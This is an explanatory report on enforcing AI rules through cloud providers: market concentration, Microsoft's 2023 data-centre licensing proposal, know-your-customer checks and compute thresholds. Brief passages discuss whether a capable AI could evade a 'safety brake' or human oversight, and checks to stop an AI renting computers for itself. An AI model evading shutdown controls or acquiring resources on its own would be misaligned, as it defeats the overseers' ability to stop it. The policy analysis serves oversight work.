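# AI compliance checks that run through commercial cloud platforms

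## What cloud companies control, and what an AI rule has to check

Governments can use compliance checks that run through cloud platforms to enforce rules on artificial intelligence with the help of the companies that own the computers. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and many developers rent at least part of what they use. A government that wants to know who is building such systems, or to stop some people from building them, can require the companies that rent out the chips to verify their customers' identities, hold a licence, keep records, or supply technical proof of what a machine ran. These rules, together with the means of checking and enforcing them, form a compliance regime. The largest cloud companies proposed some of these requirements and opposed others.

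### What a provider owns and what it rents out

A cloud provider runs data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power, cooling and network links they need. It also runs the software that divides those computers among customers and bills them for the time they use. In the most basic service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processors, storage and networks remotely and decides what to run on them. The customer owns the code, the data and the finished AI model, while the provider controls the physical machines and the customer's account and can switch off either.

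Someone who types questions into a ready-made chatbot is also using a data centre, but has no say over what the processors do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, an extended argument for regulating AI through the owners of computers, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set such services aside and focus on customers who can use the hardware as they like. They also prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud", because a company such as Meta, which mostly supplies computing power to itself, owns the same sort of machines without having much of a cloud business.

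Cloud providers differ enormously in size. The few largest, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, known as GPU clouds or "neoclouds", operate on a much smaller scale and rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI work runs. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy Research Group's estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year before.

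| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three hyperscalers together took 61 percent. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3 percent, while CoreWeave, Salesforce and the AI developer Anthropic had 2 percent each. These are shares of business customers' spending, so they exclude chips that a company keeps for its own models and include firms such as Salesforce and Snowflake that mainly sell software. They are therefore a poor guide to who has the AI chips, though a decent one to who has the customers.

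### Why a regulator would start with the data centre

Policy writers call the most capable current AI systems "frontier AI". Heim and colleagues describe how developers train and run these systems in data centres that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for this work. Training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, takes weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results throughout, so it helps to put them close together on very fast links. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to spread out, but a service with hundreds of millions of users still needs a great many chips.

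Few companies can afford to build large-scale computing infrastructure for AI. Microsoft reported spending $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026, up from $64.6 billion the year before. That figure covers more than AI, but it gives some idea of the spending a new entrant would have to compete with. The cost of building encourages developers to rent, and economies of scale tend to concentrate the rental business among a handful of owners.

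This concentration is convenient for a regulator. Synergy's estimates name 21 companies with a share of around 1 percent or more of cloud infrastructure spending, including most of the Western and Chinese firms one would expect to matter. Even counting smaller GPU clouds and developers that build their own infrastructure, probably only dozens of operators could host a frontier training run. They have at least thousands of customers, but most are irrelevant to a rule about frontier AI, and a rule that applies only to very large jobs can leave them alone.

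A second reason to go to cloud providers is that they can give governments a source of information besides developers. Governments mostly learn about frontier AI from what developers choose to tell them, and Heim and colleagues point out that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Providers already collect billing details and basic data on how customers use the hardware, though they do not normally see customers' code or data.

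The proposal gives providers four jobs. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold high-level information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators could later trace a dangerous system to a real person or company. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a developer that must report large training runs has done so. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Keeping a log leaves very little to the provider's judgment, but deciding that a customer has broken a rule and shutting down its work leaves a lot, and the customer may suffer heavy losses if the provider is wrong.

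Governments have given private companies such jobs before. Airlines verify passengers' identities and must refuse boarding in some cases, banks keep records and block suspicious transfers, and some countries make telecoms companies keep data on their customers' activities. Some laws already require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

Checks that run through cloud providers miss developers with their own data centres, which have no outside provider to check on them. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to treat a company's internal use of its computing power like a sale to a customer. That would bring internal use under the rules, but the company would still be reporting on itself. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are not accountable to the US or the EU for what happens in their Chinese data centres.

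### The four questions

Almost any rule about who may train or run powerful AI requires answering some mix of four questions, and a different mechanism is meant to answer each one.

- Who is using the chips? Identity checks claim to answer this. The usual name is know-your-customer (KYC), a duty taken from banking to verify who a customer is and to watch for suspicious use.
- How much computing power are they using? A licence can settle this by obliging the operator of a data centre to measure and report large jobs. A licensed data centre is a facility that may train or run certain AI systems because its operator holds a government licence, an idea that Microsoft put forward in 2023.
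- What are they using it for? Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded, claims to show this without giving the provider or the regulator a look at the code.
- Where are the chips? Export permissions claim to control this, because the government that grants them can approve particular buyers and destinations before the chips leave the country.

The division in the list is only approximate. A licence can carry conditions on any of the four points, and an export permission usually depends on who the buyer is as well as where it will put the chips. The questions also depend on one another. Suppose a rule bars companies controlled by a particular foreign government from training models above a certain size. To enforce it, somebody has to establish who controls the customer, add up the computing power across all of its accounts, possibly with several providers,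 and tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model. If the rule applies only within a national border, they also need to know the location. A provider that gets the customer's identity wrong will fail to enforce the rule, even if its other three answers are correct.

### One company in several roles

Cloud companies rent out computers, but they also build AI models and own large stakes in the developers that rent from them, which complicates compliance checks.

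Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), citing the company's final prospectus, reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon would hold 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares, but a cap that Amazon chose not to waive currently prevents this.

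None of this stock carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. So neither Amazon nor Google can give Anthropic orders as a shareholder. They have more leverage as suppliers and distributors. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. The marketplaces take a fee, and according to Lichtenberg they also let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and terms.

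OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has similar ties to Microsoft. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reported a stake of about 25 percent in OpenAI and $24.1 billion in revenue from it. That revenue is growing quickly. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported $10 billion for the following quarter alone, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft said that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

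In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and that the two companies would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract. OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. GeekWire reported that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the $110 billion funding round, so the full $50 billion would buy roughly 6 percent of the company. In April, OpenAI (2026) published new terms with Microsoft. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and normally gets its products first, but OpenAI can now sell them through any provider.

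If a government required a licence for large training runs, and made cloud companies check for it and cut off anyone without one, Amazon would itself be regulated, since it runs data centres and trains its own Nova models. It would also supervise other regulated companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent its chips. Amazon competes with both and owns part of them. If customers needed attestation to prove what they had run, Amazon could sell them the service that produces it. Google and Microsoft would be in much the same position.

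It is hard to predict how a cloud provider's financial interests would affect its compliance decisions. Microsoft would lose about a ninth of its revenue if it cut off OpenAI, which gives it a strong reason to interpret the rules leniently. Google might gain customers for its Gemini models if Anthropic's next training run had to wait two months for a compliance review, but the delay would also hurt Google's investment in Anthropic and a customer that owes it more than $100 billion. A regulator who saw only the delay would have trouble telling whether caution, commercial advantage or a backlog caused it.

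Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus. Lichtenberg reports that the company describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warns investors that these providers might put their own computing needs first, or learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their competing products. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is good evidence of a conflict but doesn't show that any provider has exploited it. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, has also said that the investment stakes create deep conflicts.

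Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers able to support AI on a large scale and to customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is a fair answer to the worry that checks would burden the whole cloud market. It is less reassuring about conflicts of interest, because hyperscalers compete with and invest in the few customers left in scope. The older precedents do not help much either, since an airline that checks passports is not in the same line of business as its passengers.

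### Lock-in and market power

Critics of cloud-based compliance often say it would entrench the big providers. This claim has two possible meanings, which require different evidence.

Vendor lock-in is a customer's inability to leave a supplier without large costs. The switching cost is everything the customer must spend or lose to change supplier, which can include rewriting software, moving data, retraining staff and, under a compliance regime, repeating the checks elsewhere. Market power is a supplier's ability to keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. It depends on the choices open to all customers, whereas lock-in concerns a customer who has already chosen a supplier.

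Lock-in and market power can exist separately. A smaller GPU cloud with 1 percent of the market could build its service on unusual software that makes leaving very expensive. Its existing customers would be stuck, but new ones could go elsewhere, so it would have to offer them a good deal. Conversely, a government might license only one data centre operator, whose systems follow open standards. Its customers could move their work quickly, but they would have no other provider to move to.

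The 2026 figures don't fully fit either account. Anthropic's spending commitments make switching costly, since it would have to pay Google even if it moved all its work to Amazon. But Anthropic has commitments to both companies, and OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft, so the largest developers have at least some ability to play providers off against each other. A company that rents a few hundred chips may have much less.

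In a fast-growing cloud market, shares can shift a long way without any existing customers leaving their providers. AWS lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three, which suggests real competition for new business, but AWS's sales still grew by 39 percent over the same period.

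## Licences for AI data centres: Microsoft's 2023 proposal and what became of it

On 25 May 2023, Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* proposed that governments license the most capable AI models and, separately, the data centres that run them. The paper, which has a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, is an unusually detailed request by a hyperscaler for regulation of its own business. It came out nine days after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so it had a stake in both kinds of licence.

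### Different duties for different layers

Microsoft began with the technology stack, the layers of equipment and software behind an AI product. The bottom layer is the data centre, with its clusters of GPUs and fast network connections. The next layer is software that speeds up the training and running of large models, followed by the trained model, such as GPT-4. Other programs send requests to the model and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). The top layer is applications such as ChatGPT.

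The paper's example of the bottom layer is a complex in Iowa that Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use. When it opened in 2020, it had more than 10,000 GPUs and ranked among the five most powerful supercomputers in the world. A finished model can run on less specialised equipment, and Microsoft ran GPT-4 in several countries.

Microsoft grouped the five layers into three for the purposes of regulation:

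| Layer | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Applications | Existing and future laws on whatever the application does |
| Models and their APIs | Safety and security requirements before release, then a licence to deploy the model for permitted uses in a licensed data centre, with monitoring afterwards |
| Data centres and the software that speeds up training | A licence based on security, export control compliance and safety protocols for AI that manages critical infrastructure |

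Microsoft saw little need for new law on applications. Laws that bar a bank from discriminating by race when it grants mortgages also apply when the bank uses AI, and Microsoft thought existing regulators mainly needed more staff and expertise. But it wanted a new government agency for the lower layers.

The model licence would cover only a small number of "highly capable" models. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on the computing power used in training, but admitted this measure was imperfect because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities with less computing power. It wanted governments to move to a threshold based on what models can do. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test it before release, and pass several checkpoints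 along the way.

### What a data centre operator would have to do

Microsoft argued that a regulator could not enforce the model licence effectively without also licensing data centres. If a developer failed to apply for a licence, the operator supplying its computing power would be well placed to notice.

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and might also have to show that it complied with export controls. It is not entirely clear which data centres would need the licence. One passage applies it to those used for testing or deploying highly capable models, while the paper's chart covers training and deployment. Under the passage's wording, a site used only for training might not need a licence, although a regulator would get its earliest warning during training.

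The licensed operator would then have continuing duties:

- Protect models from theft and attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.
- Know the customers who access a model in sensitive uses. Microsoft left open which company should collect and keep the data.
- Help the regulator confirm that developers hold the right licences, possibly by reporting any use of computing power that looks like a large training run.
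- Help enforce export controls on both infrastructure and models.
- Keep the ability to intervene in AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

Beyond record keeping, Microsoft proposed ways to stop AI systems that run electricity grids, water systems, emergency responses or city traffic. The government would define which systems were risky enough to count, so a power company's customer service chatbot would not. Developers would build a "safety brake" into each designated system, operators would test it regularly, and the system would run only in a licensed data centre. If the controls in the application failed, the data centre operator would have a separate way to stop the system.

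The brake might work well for a system that people can safely switch off. A power grid is harder because abruptly disconnecting the software that balances it could cause the blackout the brake was meant to prevent. The data centre operator would need a safe fallback and some understanding of the grid. Microsoft expected close coordination between the grid company, the data centre operator and regulators, but did not settle who would give the order.

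Microsoft also considered whether a very capable AI could work around the brake. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, which had concluded that GPT-4 and Claude lacked the abilities needed to evade human oversight. That was reasonable evidence about the models of early 2023, and Microsoft called for further research. The finding is no longer very reassuring. By October 2026, security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had added to the pressure for regulation, according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

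### Know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft summarised part of its scheme as "KY3C", an extension of the banking duty to know one's customer. Developers of designated models would have to know their cloud. In cases such as sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer, whether developer, application provider or cloud operator, would have to know that customer. The public would be able to know its content through labels on AI-generated video, audio and other material.

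"Know your cloud" reverses the usual direction of the check, because the customer has to investigate its supplier. A developer's licence would let it run a highly capable model only in a licensed data centre, so the developer would have to check that its cloud provider held a licence. A smaller GPU cloud without one could not win the work even at half the price. This would enforce the rule efficiently, since developers with a lot to lose would do much of the policing. The agency issuing data centre licences would also decide which companies could compete for the largest AI developers' business.

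### Who could qualify

Microsoft briefly addressed the suspicion that licensing would favour large cloud providers. It said that licensed infrastructure need not belong to a hyperscaler, and that companies running critical infrastructure could build their own and obtain a licence. Model developers could also build or operate their own clouds if they met the standards. Microsoft also said that the system would ensure that developers had several vendors to choose from.

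The rest of the proposal does not support its promise of several vendors. A licensing rule excludes vendors without a licence, so the number left depends on how many can get one. The licensing chapter sets no fee, no deadline for decisions and no easier route for small operators. Microsoft described its ideas as early and in need of more development, so it would be unfair to expect a finished statute, but these details would largely determine the effect on competition.

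Among the possible applicants, Microsoft already had guarded sites, a large security business and long experience of audits. A power company would know its grid far better than Microsoft does, but would probably have to hire people who can protect AI models and build a second means of intervention separate from its main application. A GPU cloud might have the technical staff, but would have to spread the fixed costs of qualifying over fewer customers.

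Microsoft's proposal also allowed developers to qualify for a data centre licence themselves. In 2023, OpenAI relied on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it. To become independent, it would have needed a comparable facility and a licence to run it. Some developers can now afford this. But Microsoft wanted the data centre operator to report suspicious training runs and confirm that the developer was licensed, which brings back the problem of self-reporting if the developer runs its own data centre. Governments could send in outside inspectors, but that would weaken the case for relying on cloud companies.

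The safeguard therefore addresses the charge that Microsoft wanted the law to reserve this market for hyperscalers, but not the charge that hyperscalers would find the requirements easiest to meet. Microsoft also promised to help governments set the threshold, define the licence conditions and enforce them. Governments needed that expertise, but a company that helps write licensing rules is likely to think of good practice as roughly what it already does, even if it acts in good faith.

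### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

Altman had made a licensing agency his "number one" recommendation for AI safety, according to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. The agency would have had the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Microsoft endorsed the idea and proposed licensing data centres too. In 2023, the data centre licence would have affected OpenAI mostly by placing new duties on its supplier, Microsoft.

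A week before Microsoft's paper, Google published a policy paper recommending that governments direct sector regulators to update their existing rules and enforcement to cover AI. Microsoft quoted this advice with approval because it wanted the same for applications. One advantage of this approach is that a medicines regulator knows more about clinical trials than a new AI agency would. Another is that no single office becomes the gatekeeper for the whole industry. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, because no sector regulator would have an obvious reason to examine it. Microsoft proposed the extra licences to fill that gap.

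Amazon joined Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in making the voluntary commitments on testing and security that the White House announced in July 2023. The commitments did not include a licensing requirement, so they are poor evidence of whether Amazon would have accepted one.

### The objection from open-model developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. They object that licensing would make such releases impossible for the models it covered. Microsoft's proposal would license a highly capable model for permitted uses in a licensed data centre and require monitoring after deployment. A developer who publishes the weights cannot guarantee any of this, because others may run the model on unlicensed machines for unapproved purposes.

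Supporters of licensing can reply that the rule would affect very few open models. Microsoft said that it did not want to regulate the wider range of AI models, and acknowledged the importance of smaller open-source ones. Supporters can also argue that the rule is meant to restrict release, because a developer can never reverse the release of a model and so should not release one that could help someone cause a disaster. Microsoft noted that moving weights across borders was already trivial, and so is moving them from a licensed data centre to an unlicensed one.

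Open-model developers have two good responses. First, a fixed threshold for computing power covers more and more developers as chips get cheaper, and ends up including models that are no longer at the frontier. Second, Microsoft's scheme would favour companies that sell access to models through their own data centres, which would carry on much as before. Independent researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, and businesses can run one without depending on a particular cloud. Under the scheme, they would lose these freedoms for the most important models.

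The objection is strong against the deployment condition but weaker against a licence that covers only training sites. A government could require tight security while a developer trained and tested a model, then decide separately whether the developer could publish the weights. Microsoft's proposal tied the security rules to the decision on publication, which made the regime easier to enforce but much harder for open-model developers to accept.

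Competition scholars worry more generally that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that they often do, and that control over who may enter the industry is one of the main things they want. Microsoft's proposal fits this pattern in some ways, since an established company was asking for a licence that it would probably obtain. But the proposal would also have given a regulator power over Microsoft's data centres and over OpenAI, its most important AI partner. Rules that burden an established company heavily can still benefit it on balance, and they can benefit the public too. The conditions of the licence and who could meet them are therefore more informative than Microsoft's motives.

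### Versions for other countries

Microsoft later adapted the paper for several other governments. The 2023 Indian edition of *Governing AI* kept KY3C, both licences and the statement about hyperscalers almost word for word. The Japanese edition, from autumn 2023, has the same licensing proposals. Most of the changes were local, such as references to the two countries' aviation regulators.

Microsoft also told both governments that an AI system certified as safe in one country should be able to qualify in another, much as an aircraft can fly from Delhi to New York without a refit. If governments applied the same principle to data centres, a smaller operator could expand abroad without repeating every check. Otherwise, companies that can afford a compliance team in each country would have an advantage.

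The British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI* is more cautious. Its chart still shows both licences, but the text cuts "and licensing" from the original's statement that powerful models would require "new regulations and licensing". It still proposes requiring licensed data centres for AI that controls critical infrastructure, though it drops the remark about hyperscalers there. Elsewhere, Microsoft suggests including licensing for highly capable models in a voluntary G7 code, which each country would then incorporate into its own system. Microsoft still supported licensing but made it less prominent for a government that preferred to work through existing regulators.

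### What Microsoft asks for now

The politics had changed by May 2025, when Altman and Smith appeared together at a Senate hearing on competition with China. Altman said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. According to Tech Policy Press, he thought even standards set by a US government institute were unnecessary, though they could be helpful. Smith told the senators that the race would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That seems plausible, but it is also a reason to discount what Altman said in 2023.

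Microsoft did not reverse itself as openly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that in July 2026 Smith still thought frontier models needed assessment before release. But he advised governments not to be "heavy-handed", and complained that companies faced regulation "without transparent or complete rules". He was responding to events of the previous month, when the US Commerce Department had used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of another model. Smith thought the government was right to act in the Anthropic case, but that it had only one regulatory tool and needed better ones.

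A licensing law could have set out in advance what evidence justified a withdrawal and how a developer could appeal, and the government could have enforced its decision through the data centres. But the episode shows that customers risk losing access when it depends on one government's permission. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying too heavily on a few providers. Requiring developers to use a short list of licensed data centres could increase that dependence.

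By October 2026, Smith was calling for global safety rules and complaining that washing machines faced more regulation than AI. The rules would require companies to report incidents in which AI caused harm, build in "emergency brakes" to shut down rogue systems, and submit products to government-led independent evaluation before release, according to *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also urged an emergency brake, according to *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026).

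Two of these ideas are familiar from 2023, but the data centre licence is missing from the list. Evaluation before release could lead to a licence if the evaluator could refuse permission, but it could equally produce a report that the developer is free to ignore. Licensing is also missing from the titles of the twelve posts listed in Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog category between November 2025 and October 2026, whereas one title concerns joint work on evaluation with the US and British government institutes. Titles are weak evidence, but Microsoft no longer seems to be campaigning for licences, though it may still favour them in principle.

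Microsoft's decision to drop the proposal is slight evidence against the theory that it wanted licences mainly to keep out rivals. Smaller GPU clouds have grown since 2023, so if that was its motive, it would have had more reason to press for licences. But companies also drop proposals that have little chance of becoming law.

### What governments adopted

The United States chose a voluntary system. An executive order in June 2026 set up a process for reviewing models before release and explicitly avoided formal licensing, though critics told *Fortune* that the government's actions that month amounted to something similar without the legislation. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the review can include giving officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman called OpenAI's experience of it "productive". The process applies to models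 and creates no licence for the data centres that run them. A proposed US rule would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. These requirements resemble two of the duties in Microsoft's scheme, but the rule does not include a licence.

The European Union also put the main duties on developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This covers some of the security that Microsoft wanted from data centres, but makes the developer responsible for it. The developer can rent from any cloud that lets it meet the requirement, and doesn't have to check whether the operator holds an AI licence.

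## Identity checks on cloud customers

A government can make cloud companies identify their customers without licensing any data centres. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how this could apply to the very largest AI jobs. Three months later, the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader version that would cover foreign customers of almost any size. Amazon and Microsoft objected, although Microsoft had asked for know-your-customer rules in its KY3C plan the year before.

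### From sign-up to refusal

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the rules for US banks, which must find out who owns each customer and look more closely at risky ones. Cloud providers would make similar checks on any customer whose total use of computing power passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the computing power used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023.

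The provider would usually know about such a customer well before the work began. A developer that needs thousands of chips generally has to negotiate with a sales team and reserve them in advance, and the provider already wants to know whether the developer can pay. Under the scheme, the provider would also ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. It would collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. It would then check these details against government registries.

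Companies already give most of this information to their banks, so it should be easy to collect. Verifying that the named owners are the real ones is harder, and bank regulators have not solved that problem either. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make their own spot checks, which is realistic only because so few customers would be in scope. They also want providers to confirm that each customer is a genuine legal entity, partly to prevent an AI system from renting computers for itself.

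The customer would next explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for, and whether anyone else would use it. The provider would compare these details with the government's description of a high-risk customer. Warning signs might include being on the Entity List (the US register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions), strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need. If the customer fitted the description, the provider would report it to the government but would not necessarily refuse to serve it. Other laws would determine whom the provider had to turn away, and Egan and Heim wanted one that barred sales above the threshold to companies on the Entity List unless they had a licence.

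Once the work started, the provider would add up the customer's chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). Some customers start small and keep buying, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or at least as much. They also expected the number of customers covered to grow, since the computing power used in training was doubling every six to twelve months.

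Customers can spread work over several providers, so one provider may count only part of a customer's total. Providers could compare their records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim want official guidance on this. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

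The scheme partly addressed a gap in export controls. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced US chips could still rent them, and a bill in Congress would have banned this. Egan and Heim preferred supervised access because a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and stop the service at any time, whereas the US can't recall a chip after exporting it. They also feared that a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own alternatives. But ending the service does not recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

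The history of banking suggests that enforcing the rules would be harder than writing them. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Compliance is now widespread, and it cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme covering a few dozen AI developers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but one covering every cloud customer might not.

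### Counting chip-hours

Providers bill by the hour, so they already have most of what they need to estimate how many calculations a customer has made:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the customer's software achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit number precision common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

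President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional threshold. A single H100 would need about 70 million hours to perform that many operations, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days. The warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would come after about 146 and 234 days, which gives a provider plenty of time to ask questions.

Newer chips shorten this considerably. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same precision. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical chip five times as fast as the H100.

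| Chip | Operations per hour at 40% utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70 million | 290 days |
| B200 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 31 million | 130 days |
| Five times the H100 | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 14 million | 60 days |

A threshold written in chip-hours would therefore go out of date with each generation of chips. Writing it in operations would avoid this, as long as the provider converted the hours separately for each type of chip. Faster chips also leave less time to act. With 100,000 of the chips in the last row, a developer would reach the threshold in about six days, little more than a day after the 80 percent warning. For a job like that, the provider would have to complete the identity check before the customer started.

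Bills are an imperfect guide to the size of a model. A provider may not know a customer's utilisation. If it cautiously assumed that every chip ran at full speed, it would conclude that the customer had reached 10²⁶ operations after only 28 million H100-hours. Developers also use computing power on experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim say the total may be two to four times what the final training run used. A customer billed for 70 million H100-hours might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

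These errors matter less for an identity check than they would for a licence. If the provider overestimates, one more well-funded company has to fill in some forms. The company would have good reason to dispute the estimate if it determined whether the company could train its model.

### What providers can tell without reading code

Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one for millions of users. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could probably tell the difference without looking at code or data, because they know the type and number of chips ordered, the length of the order, and how the chips are networked. A three-month order for thousands of closely connected chips looks more like training than a chatbot service. Egan and Heim suggested that patterns in network traffic might also help, but left this to later research.

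Even an accurate classifier would make many mistakes if a provider used it on every customer. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs a month, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier identifies both kinds correctly 99 percent of the time. It would probably catch all ten, but would also flag about 1,000 other jobs. Excluding small jobs first would remove nearly all the false alarms, which is another reason to start with a threshold.

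Accuracy on ordinary jobs would also be a poor guide to accuracy on jobs from customers with something to hide. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved technical problem. They think a provider could not currently establish finer details, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Some providers sell services designed to make such access impossible.

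Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers. An identity scheme mostly involves two of them, record keeper and verifier, and sometimes a third, enforcer. The fourth, securer, is largely separate. Heim and colleagues also distinguish keeping records from reporting them. In many cases, they would have the provider hold the information until the government had a legal reason to ask for it, and they would reserve automatic reports for events such as very large training runs.

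### The US proposal of January 2024

The American proposal began as a measure against hackers. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) trace it to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks. Foreign hackers often rented American servers, used them briefly and moved on before investigators could obtain records. In January 2021, shortly before the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21, but the effort stalled amid industry opposition.

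Biden's October 2023 order revived the idea and extended it to AI. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreigners used US clouds to train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers of US cloud services check their customers' identities too. Allison and Triolo saw a third purpose, to find out whether Chinese companies were renting the chips they could not buy.

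The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require each US provider of infrastructure as a service to write and run a customer identification programme. The provider would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from. It would use these to work out which customers were foreign, then verify the identities of those customers and their foreign beneficial owners before opening an account.

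Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would need a procedure for customers they could not identify, which might mean refusing, restricting or closing an account. They would also need a way to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed the check. Commerce left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had suggested collecting, because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account, and certify every year that their programme was up to date.

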